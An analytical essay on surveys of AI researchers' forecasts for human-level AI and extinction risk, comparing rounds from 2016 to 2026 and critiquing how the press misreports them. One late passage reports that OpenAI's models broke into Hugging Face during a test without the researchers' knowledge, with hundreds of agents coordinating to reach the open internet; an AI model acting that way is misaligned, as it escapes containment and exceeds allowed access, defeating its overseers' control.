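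KUOW's *Companies are programming humans 'out of the equation'*, a public radio story, says that robots will be able to perform jobs better than people by 2060, and that millions could eventually be out of work. But the 2060 date comes from the survey's question about tasks. The 50% date for the question about jobs was 2138.

Quoting only the later date would mislead people in the other direction, because it suggests that researchers expected full automation to affect almost nobody now alive. Even a short report needs both dates and a sentence saying that they conflict. Weller and Gould printed both, as did the World Economic Forum, but neither pointed out that machines could hardly master every task 75 years or more before they could do every job.

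Reporters also wrote about "the experts" as if they had agreed on these dates, although the 45-year figure is an average of very different forecasts. The World Economic Forum did mention the gap between forecasts from Asia and North America. In a post reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander was clearer about the disagreement, writing that the experts thought "a lot of different things."

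Alexander called the respondents a good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field, which is fair, but later described them as "the world's leading AI scientists" in the essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. Some of them were, but many were still early in their careers. The World Economic Forum went further and attributed the forecasts to Oxford University in its title. Oxford employed some of the people who conducted the survey.

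### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

People who understood the numbers still drew opposite conclusions from them. The clearest example is an exchange in MIT Technology Review in the autumn of 2016, before the survey's results came out.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was exaggerating the danger of superintelligence, and he objected to Bostrom's use of expert surveys to say when it might come. So he arranged a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its Fellows, an honor it gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts records the 80 answers:

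| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years from now | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the Fellows chose one of the last two answers, he concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

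Stuart Russell, one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", did consider AI a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, whose team had finished collecting its survey answers that June, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

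They also denied that the case for worrying depends on an early date. Bostrom himself thought the experts' typical estimates gave too little probability to a late arrival. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They added that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but it shows that the poll settled little.

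Etzioni's question also let each Fellow choose only one period, so a Fellow who gave superintelligence a 45% chance within 25 years would have chosen "more than 25 years". The poll therefore can't show how many Fellows thought an early arrival was a serious possibility. The 25% who chose "never" are also hard to interpret, because offering that answer as one of four options may have made it more attractive. Hardly anyone volunteered it when the 2023 survey asked about jobs.

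Dafoe and Russell's weakest argument was a historical example. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is one case, chosen because the skeptic was wrong, so we can infer little from it about how often skeptics are wrong.

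In his response of November 2, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about risk should be based on data and that the media had misrepresented the subject. He didn't answer the objection that his poll had included no questions about risk.

### Far away, so it can wait

The White House report of October 2016 took much the same view as Etzioni. By the end of 2017, according to Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, the people who called fears of superintelligence exaggerated had persuaded more people than those who raised the alarm, mainly because AI was nowhere near superhuman. The survey's estimate of 45 years fits this view, and its estimate of 120 years fits it even better.

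A late date justifies waiting only if preparation takes less time than remains, and the survey's dates can't show that. The argument for waiting also relies on the assumption that work on distant risks takes resources from work on present ones. It does when the research budget is fixed, but some research helps with both. For example, a method for working out why a program refused someone a loan might also help engineers understand a much more capable system.

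Anyone who uses the survey this way also has to account for the average forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. Nobody could have known in 2017 that HLMI wouldn't arrive by then, and a government that read only "45 years" wouldn't have known about this risk.

Critics who want more attention for present harms have a better argument that doesn't depend on dates. TVW, the public affairs broadcaster of Washington State, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is that a few organizations will control AI, because it will mediate everything people read and hear. If he is right, the problem is urgent no matter when HLMI arrives.

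### Far away, so start now

Dafoe and Russell represent the opposite use of the same dates. An even chance of HLMI within many people's lifetimes, and a median 5% chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad", seem to them and to AI Impacts like reasons to begin work early. Someone who accepts both figures, and thinks the risk doesn't depend on the date, should put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2061 and turning out extremely badly at

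0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

or one in 40. This is only a rough figure, since the 50% comes from an average curve and the 5% from a median, but few people would ignore such a risk if they could cheaply reduce it.

The survey doesn't establish the premise that they can reduce it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) states this premise openly. Its two authors expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did, but they still wanted research to begin because they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does.

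If they are right about how long the safety work takes, delaying it adds substantial risk even in the view of someone who expects HLMI late. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 30, and the safety work takes 20 years. By her estimates, the chance that HLMI arrives before the work is finished is 32% if the work starts now and 50% if it starts in ten years.

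The main objection is that early safety work may be wasted. The survey was taken in 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, and a team that had spent that year making another design safe might have had to start again. Most respondents seem to have had a similar view, since 63% thought that working on Russell's problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The objection is weaker against work that doesn't depend on a particular design, such as agreements between governments.

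Some writers now use the surveys to support far more drastic action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the world must halt the race to build superintelligence to avoid extinction. It accurately reports that 38% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming AI can outperform humans at all tasks. But a halt would also delay any good the machines might do, and the typical respondent in 2016 thought good outcomes much more likely than bad ones. Anyone arguing for a halt therefore has to weigh those benefits against a small chance of catastrophe and give a reason to think governments could enforce it.

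### Nobody knows

A third group of readers gave the answers very little weight. Within days of the preprint, Peter (2017) called the results "bizarre" in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on his Bayesian Investor blog. He had noticed that the dates for tasks and jobs conflict. *The case for AGI by 2030* calls the later survey "ultimately pretty weak evidence" and suggests that the respondents hadn't thought very carefully about jobs.

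The writer Richard Hanania reached a similar conclusion about risk in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which looks at researchers' answers from December 2024 on the chance that AI causes extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania says people can usually trust experts who agree, but that these numbers show "the field can't agree on anything".

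This describes the answers fairly accurately, but it is less obvious how a reader should respond. A person who has no idea when HLMI will come has no grounds for assuming that it is far away, so ignorance doesn't support Etzioni's conclusion any better than Russell's. People who reject the survey can also draw on other evidence. *The case for AGI by 2030* does this, giving little weight to the respondents' dates and arguing for an earlier one.

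People can also disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case the sensible aim is to reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. This argument holds for much of the range Hanania describes, though probably not for someone who puts the risk at one in a million. Anyone who argues against acting because the experts disagree would have to show that the right action depends on which of them is correct.

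### The "10% chance that this technology kills us all"

In 2026 people quote the later rounds more often for their estimates of this risk than for their predicted dates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

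Scher gives the right number for the December 2024 round but attaches it to the wrong outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from 2023, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment might mean that everyone stays alive but machines make all the important decisions and people can't take back control. A respondent who gave this an 8% chance and extinction a 2% chance would answer 10%, which Scher's version would turn into a 10% chance of everyone dying. Answers to a combined question don't show how the typical respondent would divide the total.

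Scher's paraphrase also adds the condition that people keep building more powerful AI, which the 2023 wording doesn't tell respondents to assume. Some may have given a low number because they expected governments to step in, and might have given a higher one if told that nobody would. So although his paraphrase overstates the risk in one respect, it may understate it in this one.

The choice of statistic also affects how alarming the results sound. Among the 1,321 people who got this question in 2023, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities. A writer could honestly report either figure as the researchers' view.

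Reporters have also attributed the worries of some respondents to all of them. VentureBeat's article on the 2023 round first says that respondents saw at least a 10% chance of severe disempowerment or extinction, and only much further down that roughly half of them did. In the journal version of the results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart put the share at 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

A different 10% was in the news in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This one researcher's estimate is easy to confuse with the survey's median, but it is much more alarming because it is about extinction alone and has a deadline. The newspaper's summary makes it more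 alarming still by attributing it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changing "within the next decade" to "this decade". The earlier deadline seems to come from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no percentage.

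## How have researchers' answers changed since 2016?

AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the series is now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later.

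| Answers collected | Published | Venues sampled | Respondents | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | May 2017 | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | January 2024 | Those two and four more | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | The same six | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | – | 2042 |

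The four added venues were three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The figures for the last round come from a press report by Portfolio, which doesn't give a 10% date.

The two dates for 2022, 2059 and 2060, come from the same answers, before and after the team changed its code and data cleaning. Grace and colleagues use 2060 for comparisons, but in one passage they still give 37 years, which means 2059. Portfolio uses 2059. The forecast date therefore moved 12 or 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, depending on the version.

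### The date and the distance

Researchers' predicted date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, from 2061 to 2042. The number of years remaining fell by 27, from 45 to 18, which includes the eight years that passed between the two surveys.

| Round | 50% date | Years away | Date if it had stayed 45 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |
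| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2069 |

A pension fund planning its investments needs the calendar date. Measuring how far researchers changed their minds also requires estimating what they would have answered if they had learned nothing new. That baseline would be later than 2061, because a 50% date moves later as the years pass without the event.

With an exponential curve, like those of Anna, Boris and Clara, the 50% date moves exactly one year later for every year that passes. The 2016 average curve was not far from this shape. It reached 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45 years, while an exponential curve that reaches 50% at 45 years reaches 10% at about 7. By the end of 2024, the 2016 respondents would have had to discard the roughly 9% probability they had given to the years already past. Their new 50% date would be where the old curve reached 9% plus half of the remaining 91%, or 54.5%. If the curve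 continued in an exponential shape, that was about 51 years from 2016, in 2067.

The answers from December 2024 are about 25 years earlier than the date researchers would have given if they had learned nothing since 2016, so the calendar dates understate how much opinion changed. They also understate the change between 2016 and 2022. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060, but researchers who had learned nothing would have given a date around 2065. The difference is modest, and it may be partly noise because the 2016 survey had only 259 answers about HLMI.

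The 10% date first moved later, from 2025 to 2029, and then earlier, to 2027. It was nine years away in 2016, seven in 2022 and four in 2023.

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away, and past forecasts partly support this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, and leaves open whether recent forecasts follow the same pattern. The last two ESPAI rounds, at 24 and 18 years, both fall in that range. In 2023, the median answer among respondents who gave a number of years was 20.

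A habit of always placing HLMI about the same number of years away doesn't explain why the predicted wait has fallen in every survey round. In 2016 it was 45 years, well outside the usual range. The habit may still explain where the answers stop falling. If the predicted wait is about 18 years in each of the next few rounds, that explanation will be much more plausible than it is now.

### Asking the same people twice

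Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and their co-authors ran a separate survey in late 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, so the forecast had barely changed. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, which should have made the date earlier, so opinion had, if anything, become slightly more cautious.

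The researchers also went back to a small group of people who had answered in 2016. Their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062, which was 46 years away in 2016, to 2076, which was 57 years away in 2019. The change was not statistically significant, meaning a group this small could easily produce a shift of that size by chance.

This small panel compared each person's answer with their own earlier answer, so a change in who responded couldn't produce a false trend. In the other comparisons, such a trend can appear even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI in 20 years and half expect it in 80. If one survey happens to reach more of the second group and the next reaches more of the first, the combined forecast will move sharply earlier.

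Panels also need fewer people. If *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers, *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, and *n* people answer each time, the standard error of the average change is

two separate groups: *s* × √(2/*n*)

one panel: *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With a correlation of 0.75, the panel's standard error is half that of two separate groups of the same size, so asking 25 people twice measures the change as precisely as asking two separate groups of 100. This advantage disappears if people make up a new answer each time, because the correlation is then close to zero. The gap between the dates researchers give for tasks and for jobs suggests that many of them do make up answers in something like this way, so even the panel may have measured a good deal of noise.

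The panel therefore doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, but it is evidence against their forecasts having become steadily earlier since 2016. It doesn't cover the large drop after 2022, and ESPAI has published no panel that does. Each round invites people who published at the chosen venues in the previous year or so. Some of them may have taken part before, but comparing rounds still means comparing two groups of people.

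### The drop between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 round closed in early August. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. Grace and colleagues also mention governments' first moves to regulate the technology and two widely signed open letters, one calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments and one about the risks of AI. In the next round, which opened in October 2023, the 50% date fell from 2060 to 2047.

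Chance is not a plausible explanation for the shift to earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people who had named years for fixed probabilities, using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The *p*-value was 0.0001, meaning that if opinion hadn't changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. The question format can't explain the shift either. People who named probabilities for fixed years gave later dates in 2023, as usual, but even their 50% date was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

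The change of sample is a more serious worry. The 2022 team invited a random half of the authors at two conferences, while the 2023 team invited every author it could reach at six venues. Adding conferences on, say, AI more broadly to two on machine learning could easily bring in researchers with different expectations.

Grace and colleagues checked whether adding new venues to the survey explained the change by looking separately at the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original conferences. This group made up 58% of the total, and its opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Researchers from the original conferences and those from the new venues differed by about six years on when full automation of labor would have a 50% chance of having happened, while the overall date had moved by 48 years.

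A rough calculation shows how different the newcomers would have had to be to cause the drop by themselves. An exponential curve with a 50% date of 2060 gives HLMI about a 37% chance by 2047. Suppose the NeurIPS and ICML authors still believed that in 2023. For the whole sample to reach 50% by 2047, the other 42% of participants would have needed an average of *x*, where

0.58 × 37% + 0.42 × *x* = 50%

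which gives *x* ≈ 68%. The team could hardly have missed a difference between 37% and 68%.

Changes in where respondents studied don't explain much of the shift either. Those who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and their share rose from about 30% of respondents in 2016 to 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region in 2023. In 2023 their 50% date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so moving 9% of the sample from one group to the other would shift the combined date by about one year. Even with the 2016 gap of 44 years between those who had studied in Asia and in North America, the same change would shift it by only about four years.

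Changes in the order of the questions may also have affected the answers, though this is harder to check. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions "some changes to the order and flow of the questions", and earlier questions can affect later answers. But the dates for HLMI, full automation and all four named occupations moved earlier, so the new order could explain the shift only if it pushed all of them in the same direction.

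The invitation emails may even have made the drop look smaller than it was. According to Grace and colleagues, they linked to past surveys, so some respondents could have seen the older dates just before giving their own. People tend to answer close to a number they have just seen, which would have pulled the 2023 answers back towards 2060, though probably few people followed the links.

### Evidence or excitement?

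Most of the drop therefore seems to be a real change of opinion among researchers. It is less clear whether they had good reasons for it. People who publish at NeurIPS already knew the technology behind ChatGPT, and they had watched language models improve for several years before the 2022 survey. Perhaps ChatGPT worked better than they expected, or perhaps they were caught up in the same excitement as everyone else.

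Researchers' answers about risk help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The two open letters were warnings, so if publicity had swayed researchers, one would expect them to have become more afraid. They thought HLMI was closer but didn't think it more dangerous, which looks more like a reaction to what the systems could do than to the alarm about them. This evidence is limited, though, because excitement about ChatGPT could have made people both expect HLMI sooner and feel better about it.

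The expected dates for specific tasks changed much less than the date for HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of the tasks were expected within a few years, so their dates could hardly have moved 13 years earlier. If a task was ten years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was a little under eight years away by the next survey. That shortens the wait by almost a quarter, compared with more than a third for HLMI.

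Many respondents also had no firm view for new evidence to change. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Someone who has never worked out a date may well cut her forecast from 40 years to 20 within a year because she has seen a chatbot write a decent paragraph. She may be right to shorten it, but we can learn little from the size of the change about how strong the evidence was.

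### Concern rose before the dates fell

Most of the growth in researchers' support for AI safety work came before the large shift in their HLMI forecasts. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the year by which they expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year. In 2023 that date moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose only to 70%. Portfolio gives 72% for 2024.

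Stuart Russell argues that a very capable machine will pursue its given goal at the expense of everything its makers forgot to mention. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought work on this problem was less valuable than work on other problems in AI. In 2023, 30% thought so, and 31% thought it was more valuable.

The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three rounds.

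Most of the increase in support for safety research came while researchers still thought HLMI was nearly 40 years away. This doesn't fit very well with what people on both sides of the argument about safety research often assume, which is that researchers will worry when HLMI is near and relax when it is far away.

### Who answered in 2024

The fall from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than the one before it, and the evidence for it is weaker. Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses. The team then removed nearly a quarter of the responses, leaving 1,580, because they came from people it had invited by mistake. If earlier rounds included similar people and the team didn't remove them, the samples are not quite comparable.

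The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Part of the latest decline may come from how the team counted. The 15% reported for 2023 excludes email addresses that didn't work, and including them would lower it to 14%. A low response rate increases the risk of non-response bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the 2024 results came out, argues that the earlier rounds had little of this bias, partly because the invitations kept the topic vague and the team paid people to take part.

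The most likely bias in the 2024 survey would make its date for HLMI too late. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers may expect faster progress than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found the academics more skeptical that AI progress would become explosive. The group was small and the question was different, but the result suggests that some of those who expect HLMI soonest are dropping out of the survey's sample. If so, opinion across the field may have moved further than the survey's dates did.

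### An old answer published in 2026

The 2024 results took 21 months to appear, so "2042" in an article from September 2026 reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI that month, and GPT-5 was still months away.

By early 2026, the best models were outscoring PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The institute's survey became outdated near its end, on May 8, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's new Mythos model to the benchmark that the forecasters were being asked about.

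According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. OpenAI released Astra in September, and its president hinted that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era. The December 2024 respondents gave their answers before these events.

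A small poll from early October 2026 gives some idea of more recent opinion. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Nearly two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would within five years, although 52% of those polled also thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

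These answers are about AGI, so they don't show that researchers now expect HLMI much earlier than 2042. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI is a much stricter standard, so a researcher could say that AGI exists today and still expect HLMI in 2042.

Extending the trend doesn't give a reliable date either. If the 50% date for HLMI had kept moving at its pace between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, it would now be about 2034. At its pace between the 2023 round and the one before it, the date would already have passed.

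## Do other groups of forecasters give similar dates?

Forecasts from 2026 put general AI anywhere between the present and the second half of the century. These dates alone can't show how much the forecasters disagree about AI, because they also answered different questions at different times. Two older surveys help with this. In one, the researcher asked different people about a single definition, and in the other, the researchers varied the definition they gave to the same people.

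### Polls from 1972 to 2013

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reproduce the figures from his graph: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. They print these as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so Michie was probably counting people. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

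Researchers were more pessimistic in 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference 50 years after the meeting that launched the field. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never".

In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference about AGI. The participants gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass for a human in conversation by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at another conference, whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

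These samples were small, so in 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey. They asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
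| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The median for the whole sample is the same as that of attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the responses. Many people who attend such conferences want to build general AI and presumably think they can. They also had a personal reason to reply, because Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the events and put their names on the invitation. The paper's abstract gives the result as "around 2040-2050", which represents the other three groups better than 2040 would.

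The mean 50% date was 2081, later than the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered that the chance would never reach 50%.

### The same definition for different people

Toby Walsh suspected that AI researchers who weren't working on AGI would be more cautious. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), he surveyed three groups in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. They were 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public.

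| Group | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Website readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers', although everyone saw the same definition. On average, the readers also thought that 36.5 of 70 listed jobs were at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers.

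Part of the gap may come from how Walsh recruited the readers. He put the link to the survey at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. People who reached the link were probably more interested in AI than most, and they had just read about one of its successes.

The four-year difference between the AI researchers and the roboticists means very little, because Walsh offered respondents only a few dates, including 2050 and 2075 but none between them, and estimated the medians by interpolation.

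Walsh's AI researchers gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample. About half of this gap disappears if we compare Walsh's researchers with the 29 highly cited authors, who said 2050. The time between the surveys doesn't explain the rest, since Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might make the dates earlier. His questionnaire might explain it, because respondents had to judge all 70 occupations before they reached the question about dates. Thinking about particular jobs may lead people to give later dates, as it may have done in the survey by Grace and her co-authors.

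That could also explain why the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey gave the same date, 2061, for HLMI, which is a much stricter standard. If the two groups had similar beliefs and the questionnaires didn't affect their answers, Walsh's date should have been earlier.

### Different definitions for the same people

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked one group of people when AI would be able to do different percentages of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They approached attendees at random at ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed the survey.

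The researchers also separated narrow from general AI. In some questions, any number of systems could do the tasks between them. In others, a single broadly capable system had to do them all. The combined forecasts, in years from 2018 to a 50% chance, were:

| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | – |
| 90% | 25 | 33 |
| 99% | 50 | 56 |

Respondents expected machines to take 13 years to go from being able to do 50% of tasks to 90%, and about 25 more to reach 99%. This fits the idea that a few very hard tasks determine when machines can do everything.

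Requiring a single general system added much less, about eight years at 90% of tasks and six at 99%. Even the six-year gap may be an artifact of how the team combined the answers, because the plain median at 99% was 50 years for both kinds of system. These respondents apparently thought that once machines of any kind could do nearly all paid work, a single system that could do it would follow soon after.

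The design may exaggerate the effect of the percentages. Respondents saw 50%, 90% and 99% on successive pages, so anyone paying attention would have given later dates as the numbers rose. Separate groups, each asked about one percentage, might have given more similar dates, as people often do when they can't compare the options. The 99% dates may also be slightly too early, because the team had to leave out 15 people whose answers amounted to "never".

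The sample mattered as well. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than the others in every scenario, and narrower ranges.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, answers new questions every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. It also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments about world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that the experts explained their forecasts in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. By comparison, the 2016 survey took about 12 minutes.

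Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. Its definition was a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system could cost up to five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a different definition, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

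The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI being recognized this century, so they look earlier than they would in most other surveys. To reach an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to be

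0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

which is halfway between 50% and 75%. The experts' overall 50% date is therefore about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. This is only an approximation, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet published a trend for these AGI dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its report on the round from May and June, has forecasts of catastrophes and cybercrime but no new date for AGI. However, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered twice, this is good evidence of a real but small change of opinion.

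### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute wants to score its panelists' accuracy, but nobody can look up whether AGI exists. It therefore asks them to forecast whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which it can check by counting votes. These forecasts are about panelists' future opinions as well as machines, and the institute's 2025 white paper confused them with forecasts about machines alone.

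The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario over a slow or moderate one as closest to the state of the world. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The average expert answered 23%, which the white paper reported as the chance of that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the panelists had not given a probability.

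The two numbers can be very different. Suppose an expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If *p* is her probability of rapid progress, the average share she expects is

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should answer 36%. If she answers 23%, she must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. So the published figure could have come from people who thought rapid progress very unlikely.

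Even her best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared errors, which reward forecasting the average, so she should say 36%. If it had used absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Most panelists probably didn't work this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. If others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions and has no clear meaning.

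Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected to the range of scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, so panelists who expected less had no option that described their view.

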